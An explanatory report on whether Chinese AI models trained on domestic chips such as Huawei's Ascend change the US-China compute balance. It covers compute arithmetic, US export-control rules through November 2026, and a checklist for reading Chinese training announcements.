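# Models trained on non-Nvidia chips and the US-China balance of computing power: what they would change and how to judge the evidence

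## What the question is: chips, training runs and national computing power

Companies train large AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia, an American company, had designed about half of the accelerators sold worldwide by late 2025, and these supplied roughly two thirds of all AI computing capacity, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China, and Chinese developers have begun to train models on accelerators designed by Chinese companies, which this report calls domestic chips.

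Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, published in the South China Morning Post on 17 June 2026, that no top Chinese model was known to have gone through pre-training, the most demanding stage, on domestic chips. By early December, the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned telecoms operator China Telecom had announced models they said they had trained on domestic hardware, LongCat-2.0 and the Xing 4 series. The US restrictions lose much of their purpose if China can do this as often and on as large a scale as it likes, but keep most of their force if it can do so only a few times, with chips that are hard to replace.

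### What an accelerator does

Nearly all the work inside a model is multiplication and addition on very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator performs many of these operations at once. One operation on decimal numbers counts as one FLOP, and engineers rate a chip by its FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the peak of Nvidia's H100 at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. The H100 came out in 2022 and is still the usual standard for comparison. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so a vendor can quote several speeds for the same chip. A comparison between two chips is valid only if both figures use the same number format.

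No chip sustains its peak speed, because it has to wait for data from memory and for results from other chips. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes to useful training arithmetic, is typically 20% to 60% for language models, as Erben and colleagues note.

Counts of chips often mix up dies, packages and cards. A die is one piece of silicon. Manufacturers put one or more dies into a package, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data, and sell the result as a card. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies in one package, so the same shipment can be counted as 100,000 dies or 50,000 cards.

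### Pre-training, post-training and inference

In pre-training, a model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict the next token better. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant or agent that follows instructions, usually with far less computation. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Shen found that domestic chips were widely used for inference while Chinese laboratories were still experimenting with them for the earlier stages.

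During training, developers regularly save all the model's parameters to a file called a checkpoint, which can be loaded onto a different kind of hardware. A company could therefore pre-train a model on Nvidia chips and do the post-training on Ascend chips. If it then said it had trained the model on domestic chips, that would be true only of the post-training, even though pre-training took most of the computation.

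### How much computation a training run takes

A simple rule gives the size of a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 counts the operations in two steps. To process one token, the model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) is an early source for the rule.

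The word "active" is there because most large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The parameters in the other sub-networks add no computation for that token. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) also counts only the experts in use.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, trained on 1 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²² FLOP. Using total parameters by mistake would make the estimate ten times too high. For China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters and about 17 billion active, the same mistake would make it about 17 times too high.

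Readers can also calculate the same quantity from the hardware: number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation. A thousand accelerators with the H100's 16-bit peak speed, at 40% utilisation, deliver 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and would finish the example in about 42 hours. When a developer publishes enough numbers for both calculations, readers can check one against the other.

The rule is a good approximation, though it leaves out some of the computation needed to handle long texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare the rule's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. The hardware method is less precise where outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, but Erben and colleagues report that even then the two methods typically agree within a factor of two.

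### Three measures of the compute balance

The compute balance is the ratio between the computing power that American and Chinese organisations can use. It can be measured by the chips installed, the amount added each year, or the largest single training run each country could carry out. Current estimates of the ratio differ by a factor of almost four depending on the measure.

All of them measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The unit does not account for memory or software. Epoch AI expects it to overstate the computing power of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

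According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 and China has about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself. The US lead is therefore roughly 7 to 1.

Yearly additions look far worse for China if one compares the leading chip designer on each side. Epoch AI's median estimates are that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia about 23 million, a ratio of 26 to 1. This ratio is only a proxy for the balance between the countries, because Nvidia sells worldwide, China has other chip designers and still obtains foreign chips, and American companies also install many accelerators that Nvidia did not design.

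There is no public figure for the largest training run a country could mount, so the capacity of single sites has to serve as a proxy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. The gap is smaller if China has a bigger site than Horinger, or if a developer can spread one run over several sites.

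The rule for training compute converts such a capacity into a model size. If Huawei used all of Horinger for one 90-day run, with 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, the run would use nearly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The utilisation figure is an assumption, and perhaps a generous one. Under the same conditions, Colossus 2 could do fourteen times as much.

A country can quickly increase the size of its largest possible training run by concentrating chips in one place, while its share of the world's computing power hardly changes. Between March and August 2026, Horinger grew from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents as two more buildings came into operation, which more than quadrupled the largest run possible there. But the 62,000 added were only about 3% of China's total stock, if that stock was near the 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's work on smuggling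 implies for the end of 2025.

A cut in chip supply reduces China's additions of computing power at once but affects its total stock only over years, because chips imported before a restriction keep working. Epoch AI observed in April 2026 that Huawei had become China's leading source of new AI computing power, at least on paper, when official Nvidia exports to the country paused. Huawei's rise was partly due to Nvidia's absence and did not by itself mean that China was adding more computing power.

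A large stock of chips also doesn't necessarily mean large training runs, because the same chips are needed to serve users. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power went to inference that year.

### Why "non-Nvidia" is an imprecise label

In the United States, training models on non-Nvidia chips is common. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, accelerators it designed itself. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's demand for TPUs at a million or more. Broadcom, which also supplies Google's TPUs, had begun shipping OpenAI's own chip by September 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. In the third quarter of 2026,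 Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei is expected to produce in the whole year.

An American developer that moves from Nvidia to another American chip, such as Google's TPU, gets a different design and perhaps a better price, but still relies on largely the same factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all of the chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the HBM.

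For a Chinese developer, a chip's brand matters less than whether Washington can cut off the supply of its parts, which may be possible even if the chip was designed in China. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of such parts, and Epoch AI's model projects that the stockpile will run out in 2026. A training run on 910Cs can therefore use no Nvidia chips and still depend on foreign parts that Huawei will struggle to replace. The newer Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, so a large training run on that chip would be better evidence of independence.

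### Two claims that announcements merge

News coverage of a finished training run tends to include two claims. The first is that developers can train a large model on Chinese chips. The second is that China can make enough of those chips to affect the US-China balance of computing power. The run is evidence mainly for the first claim.

*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, lists several recent training runs and cites a Beijing research director's view that Chinese models can now be trained on Chinese chips at scale. But it opens with Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, who gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it. Both statements can be true, because the director's is about what the chips can do and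 Yan's is about how much computing power a developer can get.

According to Chi and Xu, China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910C cards for Xing4.1-Preview. Huawei is expected to produce 1.5 million units in 2026, so the run used the equivalent of about 0.5% of that year's production. A country with a tenth of Huawei's output could have done the same. The run is good evidence that the hardware and software work together across thousands of cards, which had been in doubt, but it is very little evidence of how much computing power China has.

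The number of chips produced also does not show whether large models are trained on them. About half of Huawei's 2026 units are the 950PR, a version with slower memory that Huawei optimised for the part of inference in which a model reads its input. Doubling output of that chip could free other chips for training, but it would not show that anyone trains large models on the 950PR. Epoch AI has argued that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips at a cost penalty and will prefer Western ones for as long as they can get them.

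### The order in which to check an announcement

Readers can save work by first establishing what the developer claims, then asking whether the claim is credible, and only then whether it matters for the balance of computing power. If a run turns out to be post-training on another developer's checkpoint, they can rule it out as evidence about pre-training without further calculation.

1. Establish which stages ran on domestic chips, and whether pre-training began from scratch or from an existing checkpoint.
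2. Identify the chip, then find out separately who made its dies and who made its memory.
3. Compare 6 × active parameters × tokens with the number of cards, their peak speed in the format used and the length of the run. If the implied utilisation falls well outside 20% to 60%, a number is wrong or missing.
4. Set the training compute beside that of frontier models, the most capable in the world at the same date.
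5. Ask how many more such chips China can make in a year from parts that Washington cannot cut off.

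## What US export controls restrict and what they leave open

US export controls cover five things that a Chinese AI developer may need: finished accelerators, remote access to accelerators in other countries, the services of foreign chip factories, HBM, and the machines that make chips. A developer that trains on domestic chips in China can do without the first two, but controls on the other three still limit what its chip supplier can make.

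The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. In most cases it requires exporters to get a licence and announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under case-by-case review an exporter that meets the conditions has a real chance of approval.

The controls also apply to companies outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip can be subject to them if its manufacturer uses certain American software or equipment, as every leading manufacturer does. TSMC may therefore need an American licence to make a chip in Taiwan for a customer in Shanghai.

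### How the rules measure a chip

BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, so TPP is also convenient for comparing chips whose vendors quote speeds in different formats. Like the H100-equivalent, TPP leaves out memory and software.

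The main licence requirement for data-centre chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's.

### The controls up to May 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS initially used both processing speed and the speed of the links between chips to decide which chips to restrict, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion, which brought those versions under control.

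At the same time, BIS added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, then needed a licence to send these two companies the chips they had designed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Huawei had been on the list since 2019.

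In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It also tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and on the keys that unlock certain software tools. Its stated aim was to impair the ability of countries such as China to produce advanced chips.

The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days, in January 2025. The first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the parameters of some of the most advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The second rule, which covers foundries, stayed in force and became important again in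 November 2026.

Also in May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips may itself breach US rules. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably obtained the chips through unlicensed use of American technology, and that anyone who knowingly uses such goods can also be liable. The warning probably does more to limit Huawei's exports than to prevent training runs in China, because a cloud company in Malaysia that also wants to buy Nvidia chips has much more to lose than a Chinese developer with no business abroad.

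### Finished chips: the January 2026 rule

The law firm Pillsbury reports that in December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

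BIS evidently set these limits to fit the two chips. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but faster memory. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is still subject to a presumption of denial.

Exporters have to meet several conditions:

- The sale must not delay any order from a customer in the United States.
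- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from the shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited users cannot reach the chips over a network.

The testing condition also makes the charge easy to collect. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but a chip bound for China has to enter the United States for testing first, so the government can tax it as an import. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs in parallel on chips defined by the same performance thresholds.

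The January rule relaxed the policy only for users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applied if a Chinese company wanted the same H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, for example. BIS issued guidance on such foreign subsidiaries in May 2026. Chinese companies were therefore unlikely to be able to own advanced American chips abroad, but they could still rent them.

### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

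Chinese buyers need Beijing's permission to import chips as well as an American licence. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July 2026 Washington had licensed a wider group of buyers, but deliveries were still negligible. That month Beijing was reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts cited by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* saw this as temporary relief for a bottleneck in training and expected self-sufficiency to remain the goal. The reported plan came only weeks after Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, which suggests that officials did not yet consider domestic chips sufficient for the country's training needs.

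The first H200s reached China in August under Chinese import licences granted case by case. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle was Beijing's approval, even though Chinese technology companies wanted the chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stored chips equal about two thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. They would add roughly 30%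 to the 2 million H100-equivalents that China may have had at the end of 2025.

Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (18 November 2026). The chips stocked in Hong Kong could still be used if Beijing changes its mind.

This policy makes any announcement about domestic chips harder to interpret. A developer may have trained on Ascend chips because they were good enough, or because Washington or Beijing had cut off the alternative. Only the first reason is much evidence of the chips' quality, and in 2026 Beijing's restrictions were often a plausible explanation.

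### Remote access: the November 2026 rule

For years, renting was the largest gap in the controls. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent out chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them without a licence. A later section estimates how much capacity Chinese companies rented this way.

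*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closed much of this gap on 19 November. As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, and BIS collects comments afterwards. Unusually, the text came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

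A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 across all the chips involved. BIS will review applications case by case, so some large rentals may continue with its approval.

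The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, according to Morrison Foerster.

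Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, are exempt. A Chinese social media company could therefore keep a large cluster abroad for its recommendations. If it used the same chips to train a language model, the exemption would no longer apply, but outsiders might find it hard to detect the training.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore still build data centres in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, but it needs a licence if it knows that Chinese customers will get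 more than the threshold there.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of an H100 gives the limit in chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A cluster of 50,000 cards, each as fast as an H100, would have an aggregate TPP of about 790 million, or 66 times the limit. With cards half as fast, the aggregate would still be 33 times the limit.

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s deliver about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, enough to train the earlier example, a model with 10 billion active parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, in a little over two days. Training Llama 3.1 405B would take about four years on those chips, compared with about three weeks on 50,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

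Below the threshold, a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for experiments, small models, some post-training and serving a modest number of users. That is not enough to pre-train anything close to a frontier model in a reasonable time.

Spreading the work over several sites would only partly avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which are sites networked so that they can operate as one. A company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten separate sites and stay below the limit at all of them. This would work for inference, because each site can serve users on its own. But chips in a single training run must exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites to allow this would probably make them count as linked.

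### Foreign foundries

The third part of the November rule affects domestic chips most directly. A Chinese company can design an accelerator and have a foreign foundry make it. To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a controlled data-centre accelerator. Until November 2026, a foundry could overcome this presumption if the designer was on an approved list, an approved company packaged the chip, or the designer qualified as "authorised" under separate criteria (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

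In practice, TSMC could previously check the computing power and other technical features of designs from certain Chinese customers and make the chips that fell outside the controls. The Straits Times reported in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) that TSMC can no longer do this for these customers. Their advanced chips now need a licence unless an exception applies. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no mainland Chinese company.

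TSMC has told its staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below, according to two people familiar with the matter. (Smaller numbers mean a more advanced process, and most leading AI chips use 7 nanometres or less.) The affected customers can generally still order chips at 28 and 40 nanometres, provided that the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging, which joins dies and memory close together. These limits rule out a competitive training accelerator. TSMC will also check customers' parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, which should make it harder to order through a subsidiary in another country.

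The Straits Times also cited a source with direct knowledge who said some Chinese designers of AI chips had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters, which supplied the report, could not verify the arrangements. If the source is right, TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips, made some of the chips that count as domestic because a Chinese company designed them. These chips will keep working for years, so a developer could announce a training run on them in 2027 or 2028 even if no more are available. It is therefore useful to know when and where any chip from a designer other than Huawei was made.

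Huawei had less to lose from this change, because the Entity List had already cut off its official access to TSMC and it had turned to SMIC. Its Chinese competitors may now have to do the same. That could strengthen Huawei's position in the short term, but it would also leave more customers competing for SMIC's limited capacity.

### Which controls still affect a domestic chip

The table shows how each type of control affects a Chinese developer that trains on domestic chips in a Chinese data centre.

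| What the control restricts | Does it still affect the developer? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Hardly | The developer imports none; the May 2025 warning on Ascend chips matters mainly outside China |
| Remote access | No | The developer uses chips at home |
| Foreign foundry services | Depends on the chip | Strongly if TSMC or Samsung makes the dies, not directly if SMIC does |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, in most cases | The supplier needs stockpiled, smuggled or Chinese-made HBM |
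| Chipmaking tools | Yes, indirectly | Chinese chip and memory factories need foreign machines to expand and improve |

When China makes its own chips, it no longer depends on foreign foundries but depends more on foreign chipmaking tools. If SMIC makes the dies and a Chinese company makes the memory, Washington can no longer stop the finished parts at a border. It can still restrict the machines, spare parts and software that both factories need. These restrictions take longer to work because machines already in China keep running. A later section estimates how much the limits on memory and tools reduce China's output.

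The controls can affect a domestic training run long before it begins. When Huawei sells a finished Ascend cluster to a developer in China, there is no American export to block. But Huawei's ability to supply more clusters of the same size depends on decisions about memory and chipmaking equipment that Washington and its allies may have made years earlier.

### Bills in Congress and developments since November

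Two bills would extend the controls. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, matters more for China's domestic chips because tighter limits on equipment would directly affect Chinese factories. Equipment is also an area where the United States depends on its allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply, in June 2026, but the bill remained a source of tension between the two governments, according to *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (Martindale, 2026).

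The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would write controls on remote access into the export-control statute, where only Congress could repeal them. The November rule already controls some remote access, but a later administration could withdraw it, just as the November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

The November rule had its first effects within days. TSMC and Samsung suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Straits Times. China warned of retaliation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country could help the US check how AI chips are used and would not allow anyone to circumvent the controls. His government's cooperation matters because BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

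BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise companies to address the threshold and how linked data centres count towards it. If BIS raised the threshold tenfold, to about 7,600 H100s, a Chinese company could rent enough computing power at one site to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B in about five months. BIS's licensing decisions for existing data centres by mid-February will have a more immediate effect on how much rented capacity Chinese developers lose.

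## Reading the announcement: what was trained, and on which hardware

The November rule gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to train on domestic chips and to advertise it when they do. Their announcements tend to use phrases such as "trained on Ascend" or "full-process domestic training", which can describe anything from a few days of fine-tuning to months of pre-training. Readers can narrow the meaning by working out how much of the training the claim covers, comparing the headline with what the developer wrote, and looking for independent evidence about the hardware.

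### A ladder of claims

The table sorts claims by how much of the work ran on domestic chips, starting with the smallest claim.

| What ran on domestic chips | Example |
|---|---|
| Inference only | DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's Ascend systems, April 2026 |
| Post-training of an existing model | SLAI T-Rex, a project that post-trained DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend 910C chips, June 2026 |
| Pre-training of a small model or an image model | GLM-Image, January 2026; JuZhou 1.0, 2026 |
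| Full pre-training of a large model | TeleChat3-MoE, December 2025 |
| Every stage, including failed experiments and the making of synthetic data | No documented case by early December 2026 |

LongCat-2.0 and Xing4.1-Preview belong with TeleChat3-MoE if their developers' accounts are right. The ladder is not chronological, since TeleChat3-MoE came out before most of the smaller claims in the table and many Chinese developers still use domestic chips only for inference.

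### Inference: DeepSeek-V4

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026. Huawei then announced that its full line of Ascend supernodes supported the model, according to CGTN's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model adapted for Huawei chips* (2026). A supernode connects the chips of many servers through fast links so that they work almost like one machine. To support V4, Huawei needed only the finished parameters and software that performs the model's arithmetic on Ascend chips, whichever chips DeepSeek had trained it on.

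Even inference can take a lot of work on these chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how engineers deployed two large models on 16 Ascend 910 cards. They had to patch the source code twelve times and switch off several performance features to get correct answers. They also needed extra tools to cope with recurring device faults.

Training a model is harder for chips than running it. They also have to calculate the corrections to the parameters, hold several extra numbers in memory for each parameter, and exchange results with thousands of other chips for weeks. A chip can therefore be good enough to run a model but not to train it. When a vendor announces that its chip runs a model, readers learn nothing about how the developer trained it.

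DeepSeek-V4 may have used Huawei chips for training as well as inference. According to Particle.news' *DeepSeek Debuts V4 Preview With 1M‑Token Context, Tuned for Huawei Chips*, Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. "Part" could mean a share of pre-training or a short test during post-training. The statement is too vague to move V4 up the ladder, but it is a reason not to claim that DeepSeek trained V4 without any of Huawei's Ascend chips.

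### Post-training: SLAI T-Rex

In June 2026 a team from Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger version, on Ascend 910C chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 49 billion of them active. The often-repeated figure of at least 1,000 chips comes from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

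*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is good evidence that Ascend hardware can handle training steps on a model of this size. The team adjusted all the model's parameters, while less demanding methods of post-training change only a small fraction. It started with an openly available training recipe and raised utilisation from 11.67% to 34.22%, which is within the usual range for language models.

The run itself was probably small. Its purpose was to make the model better at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, and the team prepared about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning. If these averaged 10,000 tokens each, which is an assumption, one pass through them would take:

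6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is less than a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The team also trained on a larger body of text before the fine-tuning, so the total was higher. Still, the example shows that a project can involve one of the world's largest open models and need very little computation.

The team calls that earlier stage "continued pre-training", a common term for training an existing model on more text. This report counts it as post-training because it started from DeepSeek's checkpoint. A headline that mentions "pre-training on Ascend" would be close to the paper's wording but could wrongly suggest that the model was trained from scratch on those chips. Readers can check whether the developer says it trained the model from scratch.

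Headlines also misattributed the work. Mugglehead's *DeepSeek reportedly completes major AI training run without Nvidia chips* (2026) credits DeepSeek in the title, but the article describes a project by Huawei and its research partners. Anyone can post-train a model with published parameters, so the project was no evidence that DeepSeek had moved its own training to Ascend.

### Small models and image models: GLM-Image and JuZhou 1.0

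In January 2026, the Beijing developer Zhipu released GLM-Image, a model that generates pictures, and said it had carried out the whole training process on Ascend chips. But according to Zhipu's model card, the 9-billion-parameter part that plans each picture started from GLM-4-9B, an existing language model. The claim therefore does not establish which chips Zhipu used to train GLM-4-9B.

JuZhou 1.0 is a much smaller image model, designed to run on a phone. The subtitle of the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as "Trained Entirely on China-Developed AI Accelerators". The developers, a team at HSW Group, used 224 K100 accelerators from the Chinese designer Hygon, each with a peak of 196 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit format. Together these have the peak speed of about 44 H100s:

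224 × 196 ÷ 989 ≈ 44

The word "entirely" applies only to the training of the image generator and its compression into a faster version. The team made its 9 million training images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a model from the British company Stability AI, and used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to translate the descriptions into Chinese. It tested the finished model on Nvidia V100s to compare the results fairly with those of other models.

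Small runs like these avoid the main difficulty of large ones, so a developer that succeeds with 224 chips may still fail with 8,192. If every chip fails equally often, the larger cluster has about 37 times as many failures. It also has to move far more data between chips.

### Large models: TeleChat3-MoE

China Telecom reported training on 8,192 Ascend devices almost a year before it announced Xing4.1-Preview. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. The researchers say they trained all three "end-to-end" on Ascend hardware and used the 8,192 devices for the largest.

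This is compatible with what Shen wrote six months later about pre-training on domestic chips, because Shen was writing only about China's top models and TeleChat3-MoE was not widely regarded as one of them. A model's size is a poor guide to its quality, or even to how much computation went into it. A developer can train a trillion-parameter model on relatively few tokens and end up with a weak model. Readers therefore need the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters to judge a claim of full pre-training.

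Readers also need to know what "device" means. Ascend developers often call an accelerator an NPU (neural processing unit). On a 910C, which has two dies, either term could mean the whole package or a single die, so estimates of the run's size can differ by a factor of two.

### Every stage of development

Developing a model takes much more computing than the final training run. Developers test designs on smaller models, abandon runs that go wrong and often use other models to write training data. A company could do all this on Nvidia chips, do only the final run on Ascend chips and truthfully announce that it had trained the model on domestic hardware. Losing access to Nvidia chips would still set back its work on the next model.

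Before the main training run for TeleChat3-MoE, Liu and colleagues compared training on Ascend with training on other hardware to find errors. This was sensible engineering and may have taken very little computing power, but it means the team had another type of hardware available and found it useful.

Synthetic data adds a less visible form of dependence. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), found that Chinese organisations were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train competing models. Developers who train on this output benefit from computation that an American company has already done, mostly on chips that China cannot buy. A model trained on Ascend chips at every stage can still get some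 of its ability from that computation.

No Chinese developer of a large model has published enough to support a claim about the hardware used at every stage, and few developers elsewhere have. Readers should treat such a claim as unproven unless the developer also explains where its experiments ran and where its synthetic data came from.

### Comparing the headline with the developer's words: Xing 4

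In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), China Telecom's paper on its newer series, Hu, Yang and colleagues write that the smaller model, with 29 billion parameters, was "trained entirely on Ascend NPUs". For the 285-billion-parameter model, released as Xing4.1-Preview, they claim only that it was pre-trained on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards.

The chapter on post-training does not name a chip. It describes one pool of devices that generates answers and another that updates the model. The software it mentions, Slime and SGLang, is common on Nvidia systems, but SGLang also runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, so the software does not establish which chips were used.

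Press reports in late November blurred the distinction:

- 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, stated on 29 November that China Telecom had trained the larger model from start to finish on the 8,192 cards.
- Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, used the phrase "trained end to end" on the same day. Further down, the article describes only pre-training on those chips.
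- 云鹏 (2026), in *国芯训国模，真交卷了*, writing for the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi a day later, kept closer to the paper and wrote that the model had completed its pre-training on the chips.

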